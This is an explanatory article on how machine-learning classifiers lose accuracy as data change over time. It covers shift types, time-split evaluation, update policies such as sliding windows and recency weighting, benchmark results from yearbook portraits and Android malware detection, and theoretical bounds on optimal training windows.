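# Temporal Generalisation of Classifiers: Training on Recent Data, Updating and Forgetting

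## What does it mean for a classifier to generalise over time?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a headline, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers train it on examples whose classes they know, then use it on inputs whose classes they don't. The standard account of why this works assumes that the training examples and the new inputs are random draws from the same probability distribution. That assumption becomes less realistic over time, because fashions, vocabularies and customers change after the training examples are collected. A classifier generalises over time if it stays accurate on periods later than its training data. Whether training on more recent data helps with this, and how much older knowledge the classifier loses as a result, depends on many factors.

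School portraits are a good first example. *A Century of Portraits* (Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues, 2015) collected 37,921 front-facing photographs of American high-school seniors from yearbooks of 1905 to 2013. The format hardly varied over the century and men kept wearing suits, but women's hairstyles went from finger waves in the 1930s to pin curls in the 1940s and 1950s, the bob and the "winged" flip in the 1960s, and long hair and Afros in the 1970s. Smiles also grew much broader between the 1900s and the 1950s.

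*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of five datasets that change over time, uses these portraits to test classifiers that label students as male or female. It leaves out the years before 1930, which had too few pictures, and shrinks each photograph to 32 by 32 grey pixels. The classifiers are trained on portraits from before 1970 and tested on later ones, where their accuracy drops substantially. Training favours any cue that separates the two labels in the training years. A pin curl, for example, is excellent evidence that a student is female in 1950, but hardly anyone wears one by 1990.

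### Three ways for data to change

Yao and colleagues give each time step t its own distribution P_t over pairs of input and label. Training data are drawn from a mixture of the earlier distributions, and test data from a mixture of the later ones. Temporal shift is a change in P_t over time. It need not happen at every step, so P_t can stay the same for years and then change.

The pair of input X and label Y can change in three ways, and one example from *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) can illustrate all three. A program sorts property news into relevant and irrelevant articles for a reader looking for a flat. Articles about dwelling houses are relevant to her, but articles about holiday homes are not.

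- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the link from input to label stays put. The news site gets a new editor and the writing style changes, but dwelling houses remain relevant.
- **Label shift** is a change in the class frequencies, P(Y). A crisis brings more articles about dwelling houses and fewer about holiday homes.
- **Concept drift** is a change in the link from input to label, P(Y|X). The reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, so holiday homes become relevant and dwelling houses do not.

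Many writers, including Gama and colleagues, use "concept drift" for any of these changes and "real" concept drift for a change in P(Y|X). The narrow sense is the useful one here, because only a change in P(Y|X) can make an old example wrong. An article about a dwelling house that was labelled "relevant" in March would be labelled "not relevant" in June, so a classifier trained on the March article learns something false. Under covariate shift, the old article is written in a style that has become rare, but its label is still right.

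Label shift can change P(Y|X) even when the articles within each class stay the same, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out in its definitions. Suppose the word "cottage" occurs in 80% of holiday-home articles and 20% of dwelling-house articles. If both kinds are equally common, an article with the word is about a holiday home with probability 0.8. If holiday homes fall to a tenth of all articles, the probability drops to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, and the best guess becomes dwelling house. The old examples still represent their classes correctly, but too many of them are about holiday homes. Once the new class frequencies are known, Bayes' theorem can convert the old predictions into new ones, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains. No such general correction exists for concept drift, because the relationship between X and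 Y has changed in an unknown way.

How much old data to keep depends on whether its labels are still correct. Discarding correctly labelled examples loses information, but outdated labels teach the classifier wrong answers, and the effect grows with the number of such examples.

Real data seldom fit neatly into one of these categories. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) interpret the portraits as showing both covariate shift and concept drift. Which one applies depends partly on what counts as the input. The sex of the student in a given 1935 photograph does not change, but if the input is only "long hair", its link to the label weakens as more boys grow their hair. The link between words and labels can change in a similar way in the titles of scientific papers. Yao and colleagues mention that "neural network attack" was first a popular keyword in the security community and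 later became more common in machine learning, so the same words came to indicate a different subject category.

### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers estimate accuracy on labelled examples held back from training, usually picked at random. If the data span ten years, the training set then contains examples from all ten, so it includes the hairstyles or vocabulary on which the classifier will be tested. A time split instead puts every training example before a chosen date and every test example after it. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on systems that suggest products or films, treats mixing past and future records as a form of data leakage, meaning that the classifier is tested with information it could not have in use.

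*No Time Like the Present* (2022), on the automated moderation of online comments, compares a classifier trained on comments from the same period as the evaluation comments with one trained only on earlier comments. Both are tested on the same evaluation comments, none of which appear in either training set, so any difference in score comes from the age of the training data.

The amount by which a random split overstates performance depends on the dates and on the measure. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares random and chronological splits for three models that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. The random split overstated AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click, by about 0.014 for all three models from one starting date. The difference was within 0.001 in either direction from another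 starting date. But even at that second date, the random split gave only about half the calibration error that the chronological split did for logistic regression, the simplest model. Calibration error is the gap between predicted probabilities and actual click rates.

*TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of industrial tabular data, found that the ranking of methods and the performance gaps between them changed between random and time-based test sets. Random test sets can therefore mislead someone choosing between methods, which would be much less of a problem if they overstated every method's performance equally.

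Accuracy on held-out data from the training period is still useful, but it does not forecast accuracy on later data. The first is called in-distribution accuracy and the second out-of-distribution accuracy. The gap between them is the usual first measure of temporal decay.

### Reading a drift matrix

A single time split has only one cutoff, and how well a classifier performs on later data may depend on which year is chosen. Holzinger and Colletti therefore train classifiers at several cutoffs, test each one on every period, and arrange the scores in a drift matrix. The small example below uses invented accuracies, in per cent, for the portrait task. Each row shows a classifier trained on all data up to the end of the decade named.

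| Trained up to | Tested on 1950s | Tested on 1960s | Tested on 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 92 | 85 | 74 |
| 1960s | 91 | 93 | 84 |
| 1970s | 90 | 92 | 94 |

The diagonal (92, 93, 94) holds the scores on held-out portraits from the latest training decade, and its average is 93. Above and to the right of it lies the forward side, where the test decade comes after the cutoff: 85, 74 and 84, with an average of 81. Holzinger and Colletti call the difference between these averages, 12 points in this case, the decay. Below and to the left lies the backward side, with scores on earlier decades: 91, 90 and 92, an average of 91. (Some published matrices run time upwards, Holzinger and Colletti's included, which puts the forward side at the lower right.)

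The top row (92, 85, 74) shows how a classifier performs across the decades if nobody updates it. The last column (74, 84, 94) shows how much updating helps in classifying portraits from the 1970s. The column is the safer comparison because the test set stays the same. Along a row the test set changes, and one decade may be harder to classify than another.

A classifier's scores on different periods can be misleading because some periods have easier cases. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) trains text classifiers on Ukrainian court decisions from three epochs (before the war, during the hybrid war and during the full-scale war) and tests them on each. XLM-R Large, a multilingual language model, scored 68.2 on pre-war decisions after training on that epoch, but only 41.0 on decisions from the full-scale war. General-purpose models trained on the latest epoch, however,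 did better on pre-war decisions than on their own, which the paper explains by the pre-war cases being simpler. On each test epoch, the best general-purpose model was consistently the one trained on that epoch.

Difficulty does not fully explain the asymmetry, though. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) measures the excess loss of language models trained on text from one year and tested on text from another. In all three of its text collections, the excess loss grew with the distance between the years, and faster towards the future than towards the past. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models that train on successive monthly crawls of the web, adjusts for differences in difficulty between months by subtracting a reference score for each test month before averaging the scores on the diagonal and on each side of it.

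### Four ways to update

When new labelled data arrive, a developer has to decide what to do with the old. Three of the four common policies are versions of one formula. Let D_t be the examples from period t, f_θ the classifier with adjustable parameters θ, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. At the present period T, training looks for

$$\hat\theta_T=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

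where a_t is the weight on every example from period t. The choice of weights is the policy:

- **Cumulative training** sets a_t = 1 for every period. This is ordinary training to minimise the average loss, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), on the whole archive.
- **A sliding window** sets a_t = 1 for the last w periods and 0 for everything older.
- **Recency weighting** keeps all periods but gives newer ones more weight, typically a_t = e^(−λ(T−t)), so that the weight halves every (ln 2)/λ periods.

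With three decades of portraits and a half-life of one decade, the weights under recency weighting are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. At λ = 0 the policy becomes cumulative training, and at a very large λ it approaches a window of one period. *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error* (2018) treats window length and decay rate as two ways to control the speed of forgetting, which is fast when the window is short or the decay rate is high. Jain and Shenoy (2022), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, tune λ on a small validation set from just after the training period. Their weights depend on the example as well as its age, since some topics on social media last for years and others for days.

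In sequential fine-tuning, the fourth policy, the developer continues to train the existing model on data from the newest period alone. The formula does not cover this policy because θ_T depends on θ_{T−1} as well as D_T. Gama and colleagues note that limited computing resources may force a system to discard examples after using them.

In sequential fine-tuning, the order of the periods matters. Suppose a model is a single number, and each update moves it halfway towards the average of the new period. If three periods have averages of 10, 20 and 30, the model starts at 10, moves to 15 and ends at 22.5. With the periods reversed, it starts at 30, moves to 25 and ends at 17.5. Cumulative training on equal amounts of data gives 20 in both cases. Each update in this example halves the influence of everything before it, which is a form of recency weighting. Jain and Shenoy cite work that establishes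 such an equivalence for online learning. For a neural network, the resemblance is only rough. How much the influence of old data fades depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps, and is not set separately for each period. A weighted loss also allows many passes over the old examples, which sequential fine-tuning rules out.

Training only on new data can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of accuracy on earlier data. Replay is a compromise that mixes stored older examples into the new training set, and the rule for filling the store determines how much weight older and newer examples get. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, describe the two extremes, a store that samples evenly from everything seen so far and one that keeps only the most recent examples, which amounts to a sliding window.

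Any of these policies can apply to all or part of a network. With a frozen encoder, the developer leaves the weights of a pretrained network unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its outputs, so an update changes far fewer parameters.

### Accuracy now, later and before

An updated classifier can be better in three ways, each shown in a different part of the drift matrix. The diagonal shows accuracy on the current period. The forward side shows accuracy on periods after the last training data, usually called forward transfer. The backward side shows how much accuracy the classifier keeps on past periods.

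The three measures can rank training methods differently. Suppose that, after the 1970s, cumulative training gives 94% on the 1970s, 86% on the 1980s and an average of 91% on the two earlier decades, while sequential fine-tuning gives 96%, 84% and 76%. Anyone who looks only at the diagonal would choose fine-tuning. Its two-point advantage there comes from a closer fit to the 1970s and does not carry over to the 1980s.

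Accuracy on current data is the easiest of the three to measure but the least like actual use, because a deployed classifier only receives inputs that postdate its training. Lin and colleagues measured the difference on ten successive periods of Flickr photographs from the decade to 2014. Every method they tried scored 0.5 to 2.8 points higher on held-out pictures from its latest training period than on pictures from the next one. They recommend testing each model on all the data from the next period before adding that data to the training set. This provides more data for both training and testing, but it leaves no held-out examples for measuring how well the model still classifies data from earlier periods.

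Lin and colleagues accept that loss, reasoning that an outdated task may matter less than the present one. That seems right for a spam filter, but it is plainly wrong for a tool that has to label a historical archive, and doubtful wherever old conditions return. Gama and colleagues list recurring concepts among the standard patterns of change and give fashion as their example. A classifier that has forgotten the styles of the 1970s will do badly when those styles return.

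A figure for future accuracy should also state how far ahead it was measured. In the invented matrix, the classifier trained on data up to the 1950s scores 85% one decade ahead and 74% two decades ahead. Yao and colleagues report both the average accuracy over future periods, which would be 79.5% here, and the accuracy in the worst period, which would be 74%. Developers who cannot retrain have to consider the worst period, while those who retrain every year can accept a model that performs badly after five years.

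## How much accuracy do classifiers lose as time passes?

Published losses range from a point or two to more than half of a classifier's score, depending on the task, the dates and the design of the test. Wild-Time, by Yao and colleagues, has six tasks built from five datasets that later studies reuse. The datasets are the yearbook portraits, the titles of scientific papers, satellite images to sort into 62 kinds of land use, HuffPost headlines to sort into 11 news sections, and hospital records. The hospital records are used for two tasks: predicting from a patient's diagnosis and treatment codes whether the patient will die in hospital, and whether the patient will be readmitted within 15 days.

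The benchmark has two protocols. The main one uses a single, fixed time split. In the other, the streaming protocol, the researchers update the classifier at every time step and test it on the next few, such as the next ten years for portraits or the next three for headlines. The scores below come from the fixed split and are all for ordinary training (ERM).

| Task | Training years | Test years | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Loss in points |
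|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 97.99 | 79.50 | 18.49 |
| Satellite images (FMoW-Time) | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.07 | 54.07 | 4.00 |
| Hospital readmission | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.00 | 61.33 | 11.67 |
| Hospital mortality (AUC) | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.89 | 72.89 | 18.00 |
| HuffPost headlines | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.40 | 70.42 | 8.98 |
| Paper titles (arXiv) | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.78 | 45.94 | 7.84 |

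The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for mortality, where the AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. (The satellite dates follow the example counts in the appendix; the main text gives a later split.)

The average loss is about 11.5 points, or 15% if each loss is taken as a share of the in-distribution score. The abstract by Yao and colleagues gives an average drop of 20%, and neither the main text nor the appendix explains the difference. Using the worst test period instead of the average over the test years gives 17.7 points or 22%, which doesn't match either. The 20% may come from an earlier version of the benchmark. One passage still mentions seven datasets, and one of the two left out of the final version had a much larger loss than any in the table. The table is therefore a safer source than the abstract.

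An average over such different tasks is a poor guide to any one of them. Guessing gets about half of the portraits right, so the portrait classifier lost almost 40% of its advantage over chance. The satellite classifier lost only about 7% of its advantage, because random guessing among 62 kinds of land use would be right less than 2% of the time. The losses for portraits and mortality are the largest but also the least certain, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 9.0 points in the out-of-distribution score over three training runs.

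The networks were small, such as a four-layer convolutional network for the portraits and DistilBERT, a compact language model, for headlines and titles. The figures therefore describe one generation of classifiers. Yao and colleagues also tried twelve other training methods. None was consistently more robust than ERM, although sequential fine-tuning did better on some tasks, including paper titles.

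### Why the benchmark cannot show how common such losses are

Yao and colleagues wanted datasets on which methods could show an improvement, so they required a substantial drop in performance. They also tried cutoff dates for each dataset that put between 40% and 80% of the data in the training period, and kept the date that gave the largest gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

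Wild-Time left out a dataset on rainfall because it had no clear gap. A classifier trained on the earlier months scored 46.1% on the later ones, against 47.6% for one trained on all months. It also left out a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, because the drop was too sudden for a benchmark of gradual change. The correlation between predicted and actual binding was 0.72 for a model trained on all years but 0.36 for one trained only on the earlier years. Wild-Time is good evidence that classifiers can lose a lot of accuracy over time, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because datasets without a drop were excluded.

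The measured loss on the portraits depends heavily on the cutoff. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, reran several Wild-Time methods with a new model for each year. Averaged over all these models, ERM scored 94.7% on its own year and 91.8% on the years that followed, a loss of 2.9 points compared with 18.5 points on the fixed split. The two designs also differ in training data, since each of these models was trained on a single year. Even so, the fixed-split loss is far larger than the typical loss for a portrait classifier.

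Accuracy does not always fall steadily over time. The portrait classifiers did better on pictures from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, although they were trained on pictures from neither period. Hairstyles in the 1990s may have been closer to those of the training years, or the sexes may have been easier to tell apart. On the satellite images and hospital records, scores do decline with distance from the training years, and on headlines and paper titles they are best in the earliest test years.

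Averaging over many cutoffs reduces the influence of such odd years. Holzinger and Colletti average all entries of the drift matrix that have the same lag between cutoff and test period, then plot these averages against the lag. The method works best at short lags, where many cutoffs contribute. At the longest lag only one pair of periods remains, so the difficulty of that test period affects the result in full.

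### Has the classifier aged, or have the data become harder?

A classifier can score low on later data because it is out of date or because the later data are harder, and retraining helps only in the first case. One can distinguish the two cases by comparing the old classifier with one trained on the test period, in the same column of the drift matrix.

Yao and colleagues made this comparison by merging the training data from all periods. Accuracy on the later data rose to 94.6% for portraits, 57.8% for satellite images, 78.1% for headlines and 52.1% for paper titles, and the AUC for mortality rose to 91.0. Training on all periods recovered about 80% to 100% of the loss on these five tasks, which suggests that most of the loss came from the age of the training data.

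Readmission is the exception. Its score fell from 61.3% to 57.2% when the training set included the later years, so the patients of 2014–2019 may have been harder to predict. Yao and colleagues conclude that difficulty does not cause the gaps on any of the tasks, but their readmission scores don't support this.

The other five results also need some caution. A classifier trained on all periods has more data as well as newer data. The test set also contains every example from the later years, and Yao and colleagues do not state that they kept these examples out of the merged training set. If some were in both, this classifier's scores are too high, and the comparison overstates the loss due to age.

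*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar comparison on more recent data. Its classifier uses BERT, an older language model, to predict engagement with questions on the forum network Stack Exchange. A version trained only once got gradually worse over the weekly test sets, while one retrained every 13 weeks on all data to date stayed much more stable. Both versions were tested on the same weeks, so harder questions cannot explain the difference, although the retrained version again had more training data.

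Iovine and colleagues turn the comparison into a ratio. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy of a model trained at time t and tested at time τ. Then

$$g(t,\tau)=\frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}$$

is the share of the attainable accuracy that the older model still reaches. They cap it at 1 for cases where the older model does better than the newer one. In the invented drift matrix for the portraits, the classifier trained up to the 1950s scores 85% on the 1960s and 74% on the 1970s, where up-to-date classifiers score 93% and 94%. The ratios are 0.91 and 0.79.

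They propose three metrics, which the same example can illustrate:

- **The Temporal Adaptation Score** divides a model's average accuracy over the next n periods by the average accuracy of up-to-date models on those periods. Here it is 79.5 / 93.5, or 0.85.
- **The Stability Horizon** is the largest number of periods ahead at which g is still at or above a chosen threshold δ. With δ = 0.9, it is one decade.
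- **The Drift Horizon** is the number of periods until the accumulated change in accuracy passes a limit λ. The running total starts at S_0 = 0 and follows S_h = max(0, S_{h−1} + |A(t, t+h) − A(t, t)| − ε), where the allowance ε absorbs small fluctuations. With ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.15, the total is 0.05 after one decade and 0.21 after two, so the Drift Horizon is two decades.

For the portraits around 1970, one model in the study had an accuracy of about 99% in-distribution and about 77% out-of-distribution. Its Temporal Adaptation Score was close to 90%, which implies that up-to-date models averaged only about 86% on the same later years. On these figures, harder data accounts for some 13 of the 22 points lost and the model's age for the other 9. Iovine and colleagues suggest that the two classes overlap more in later decades as appearances become more varied.

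This can be true even though Yao and colleagues obtained 94.6% on portraits after 1970 by training on all periods, because that figure is an average and accuracy in the worst year was only 78.6%. Some years appear to be hard even for a classifier trained on them. A model trained on a single year may also score badly because the dataset has only a few hundred portraits per year, and this would show up in the metric as difficulty in the data.

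A model with a higher Temporal Adaptation Score isn't necessarily more accurate on future data. On the satellite images, a method that protects weights important for earlier data scored 80.1% and sequential fine-tuning scored 75.9%, but fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on future years (27.1% against 26.8%). Its ratio was lower because it was also more accurate when up to date. The score is useful for estimating how much retraining would gain, but accuracy itself is a better basis for choosing which model to deploy.

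The two horizons are harder to interpret. For the satellite images, Iovine and colleagues set δ at 0.6, so a model counted as stable even if it lost up to 40% of the attainable accuracy. Fine-tuning had an average Stability Horizon of 5.1 years by this generous standard. The formula also uses the last period in which a model meets the threshold, so a model that falls below it in its second year and recovers in its third has a horizon of at least three years.

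The Drift Horizon uses plain accuracy instead of the ratio, so it doesn't separate ageing from difficulty. It even counts an improvement as drift. Its averages for the six methods on satellite images all lay between 6.0 and 6.7 years, most likely because Iovine and colleagues could observe only six years. They entered a 7 whenever a model had not crossed the threshold by then, and eight of the ten values for fine-tuning were 7. They interpret the similar averages as a common limit beyond which adaptation stops working.

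All three metrics require labelled data from the later periods, so developers can use them to explain a classifier's decline afterwards but not to predict when it will happen.

### How malware research overstated its results

Research on malicious software shows how much a test that ignores time can overstate a classifier's performance. Malware changes quickly, partly because its makers want to avoid detection, yet papers on Android malware reported scores as high as 0.99 on the usual measure, F1. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags). Plain accuracy would be misleading because, if a tenth of all apps are malicious, a program that never flags anything is 90% accurate.

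*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two well-known malware detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, while MaMaDroid uses patterns in an app's calls to Android functions. Under tenfold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, with each part serving once as the test set, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers trained both detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, Drebin's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

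Cross-validation overstated the detector's performance so much because malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split almost always puts some members of a family in the training set and others in the test set, so the detector only has to recognise programs similar to those it was trained on. In use, it also has to detect families that did not exist when it was trained.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

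1. The test uses a time split.
2. The harmless and the malicious apps in each test period come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by functions that Android introduced only recently.
3. The share of malware in the test set matches the share in use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

Breaking the third condition can hide the effect of time, even though the condition itself doesn't involve time. Suppose a detector finds half of all malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it makes 50 correct detections and 18 false alarms, so its precision is 0.74. If 900 are malicious, it makes 450 correct detections and 2 false alarms, and its precision is almost 1, though the detector is no better. With 90% malware in both training and test sets, the decay almost disappeared from the results. Drebin's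 F1 score fell only from 0.98 under cross-validation to 0.94 under the time split, and MaMaDroid's from 0.97 to 0.96.

To compare detectors over a whole test period, Pendlebury and colleagues compute the area under time (AUT). If s_k is the score in test month k and there are N months,

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac12 s_1+s_2+\dots+s_{N-1}+\tfrac12 s_N}{N-1}$$

This measure is the area under the curve of monthly scores, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. For example, monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6.

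Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that uses Drebin's features. MaMaDroid did worst, even though it had the highest best score of the three in the original papers. Cross-validation on the shared dataset would have shown little difference between Drebin and the neural network.

The neural network's advantage did not last. In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the earlier study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next four years, using 259,230 apps in all. Drebin scored 0.85 in cross-validation and 0.47 on the time split, while the network scored 0.84 and 0.36. The network was again ahead over the first 24 months, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.61, but over all 48 months it had 0.49 and Drebin 0.50, so the ranking of classifiers can depend on how long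 they are tested.

A test with inconsistent dates can also make a detector look worse than it is. In the larger study, Drebin scored 0.30 when the harmless and malicious apps came from different periods, compared with 0.47 in the realistic test. In the 2018 study, the same kind of mistake had raised its score from 0.58 to 0.77.

As with the portraits, the decline was uneven. Drebin's AUT was 0.75 in the first three months and 0.31 two years later. It recovered to 0.55 towards the end of the fourth year, then dropped to 0.14 in the last quarter. Kan and colleagues therefore recommend also computing the AUT over shorter windows. Over the four years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps but raised only 3,201 false alarms, and its scores on harmless apps barely declined.

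Android malware classifiers are an extreme case, and their loss of accuracy is a poor guide to that of other classifiers. Even within malware detection, Kan and colleagues found less pronounced drift for Windows programs and PDF files than for Android apps.

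## How much of the past should a model be trained on, in theory?

When old examples make a classifier worse, training only on recent ones avoids that error but leaves fewer examples to learn from. A model trained on few examples fits their chance features along with the real pattern, a source of error called sampling noise. Adding more history reduces this noise, but it also adds examples from a distribution that has since changed. The trade-off is easiest to see in a model that consists of a single number.

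### The best window for a drifting mean

Suppose the mean of some quantity rises by Δ every period, and each period provides n independent measurements with variance σ² around that period's mean. A developer predicts the next period's mean by averaging the measurements from the last w periods.

The average rests on nw measurements, so its variance is σ²/(nw). It is also out of date. The newest period in the window is one step behind the target and the oldest is w steps behind, which makes (1 + 2 + … + w)/w = (w + 1)/2 steps on average. The estimate is therefore too low by Δ(w + 1)/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this bias:

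$$E(w)=\frac{\sigma^2}{nw}+\frac{\Delta^2(w+1)^2}{4}$$

With σ² = 1 and n = 100, the errors are as follows.

| Window w | Noise | Bias squared, Δ = 0.01 | Total, Δ = 0.01 | Total, Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 0.0012 | 0.0029 | 0.1242 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0110 | 0.0115 | 1.1030 |

Under slow drift, training on the latest six periods works best, and using the latest 20 is slightly worse than using the latest period alone. Under the faster drift, using the latest period alone works best.

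Setting the derivative of E(w) to zero gives w²(w + 1) = 2σ²/(nΔ²). For long windows, the best w is roughly proportional to the cube root of σ²/(nΔ²). Drift eight times as fast makes the best window a quarter as long, and eight times as much data per period makes it half as long. With 800 measurements per period instead of 100, the best window at Δ = 0.01 falls from six periods to three, but the number of measurements in it rises from 600 to 2,400. A developer with more data per period should therefore use a shorter window but still train on more examples.

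A mean that always moves in the same direction is a hard case. If it instead takes independent random steps of 0.01 up or down, some of the steps cancel, and the best window is 17 periods. The best window therefore depends on whether the data keep moving in the same direction, as well as on how much they change from one period to the next.

### Effective sample size

Recency weighting replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. Let the period k steps before the latest have a weight proportional to γ^k, where γ lies between 0 and 1. (This is the earlier formula for recency weighting with γ = e^(−λ).) Over a long history, the weights sum to one if each is (1 − γ)γ^k, and the variance of the weighted average is σ²/n times the sum of the squared weights, which is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). A plain average of N periods has variance σ²/(nN). The weighted average is therefore as noisy as a plain average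 of

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

periods. That is 3 periods for γ = 0.5 and 19 for γ = 0.9, however long the archive. For any weights that sum to one, the effective number is one divided by the sum of their squares.

*Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) uses this quantity to analyse far more complex models, including neural networks. It splits the error of a model trained on weighted data into a learning error, which falls as the effective sample size grows, and a drift error, which depends on how the weights align with changes in the data.

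In the example of the drifting mean, a window and exponential weights with the same effective number of periods have the same error. The weighted average lags the target by 1/(1 − γ) steps, which equals (N_eff + 1)/2, the lag of a window of N_eff periods. At Δ = 0.01, weights with γ = 0.5 and a window of three periods both have an error of 0.0037. The best γ is about 0.69, which gives about 5.5 effective periods, close to the best whole-number window of six. The errors of the two policies differ only when the drift is not steady.

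### How much drift a classifier can tolerate

For classifiers, the theory replaces the single number with a class of candidate classifiers, such as all straight lines that divide a plane in two. A common measure of the size of such a class is its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, d is 3. Choosing from a larger class requires more examples, so d takes the place of σ². Most of these results assume one example per period, so Δ is the change from one example to the next.

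Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, introduce the problem through the story of Rip van Winkle, who slept for 20 years and woke up out of step with the world. They ask how long he could nap between single days awake and still keep up. Their model is a pure case of concept drift, in which the correct classifier changes but the distribution of inputs does not. The labels contain no errors, and each correct classifier disagrees with the next on at most a share Δ of the inputs.

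Their algorithm picks the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the most recent examples and ignores older ones. It keeps the probability of a mistake below ε as long as Δ is at most a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). The reasoning resembles that for the mean. With error-free labels, learning to accuracy ε takes about d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor. While these arrive, the target moves by up to Δd/ε, which has to stay below about ε, so Δ can be at most about ε²/d. Helmbold and Long also proved that for linear classifiers and axis-aligned boxes, no algorithm can tolerate drift beyond a constant times ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power. Discarding old examples is therefore close to optimal in this setting.

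*Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) also considers a more general model, in which the joint distribution of inputs and labels may change and no classifier in the class need be perfect. Learning to within ε of the best classifier then takes about d/ε² examples, and the same argument limits Δ to about ε³/d. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) proves that this limit is correct up to a logarithmic factor. Halving ε therefore requires drift eight times slower, compared with four times in the noise-free case.

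The same result also gives a window size. According to the summary in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023), training on the last r examples gives a sampling error of about √(d/r) and a drift error of about rΔ. The two are equal when r is the cube root of d/Δ², and the total error is then of the order of (dΔ)^(1/3). If d = 8 and Δ is one in a million, the window is 20,000 examples and each source contributes an error of 0.02. If the drift is eight times as fast, the window shrinks to a quarter, or 5,000 examples, and each error doubles to 0.04, the same proportions as for the mean.

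The figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the best window scales but not its actual length. They may be meaningless for large neural networks. At a drift of one in a million, a class with a VC dimension of a million has an error bound of 1, which any classifier satisfies.

Drift causes less error under some kinds of label noise. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, study labels that are each flipped at random, with a probability that can vary between inputs but stays below some limit under one half. The best achievable excess error is then about √(dΔ), the same as without noise, but the method that achieves it can take exponential time. For linear classifiers whose examples keep a minimum distance from the dividing line, Ma and colleagues found a fast algorithm whose error from drift scales with Δ^(1/3). They also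 gave evidence, based on an unproved conjecture, that no fast algorithm can scale better. At a drift of one in a million, Δ^(1/2) is 0.001 and Δ^(1/3) is 0.01, so the limit on computing time could matter more than the noise.

| What changes | Labels | Tolerable drift per example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifier only | No errors | ε²/d | Helmbold and Long |
| Inputs only | No errors | ε²/d | Barve and Long |
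| Inputs and labels together | Any noise | ε³/d | Barve and Long |
| Inputs and labels together | Random flips with probability below ½ | ε²/d | Ma and colleagues |

(Constants and logarithms are left out. In the last two rows, ε is the error beyond that of the best classifier in the class.)

### Which changes count as drift

The usefulness of these bounds depends on how they measure change. Bartlett used a distance that counts every difference between two distributions, whether or not it affects the classifier. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) replaced it with the discrepancy, which is the largest difference in average loss between the two distributions for any classifier in the class. Suppose the classifiers use only a point's horizontal position, and the points shift vertically from a tall rectangle above the axis to one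 below it. The older distance can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, but the discrepancy is zero because every classifier performs the same on both distributions.

For a classifier trained on the last m examples, Mohri and Muñoz Medina's bound on the excess loss has a drift term of (m + 1)Δ, which is twice the examples' average age, (m + 1)/2, times the drift per step, Δ. For a weighted average of successive models, the drift term becomes the weighted average of the discrepancies, and the noise term shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size. They stress that such bounds should not be expected to reach zero as the sample grows, because the past still differs from the future.

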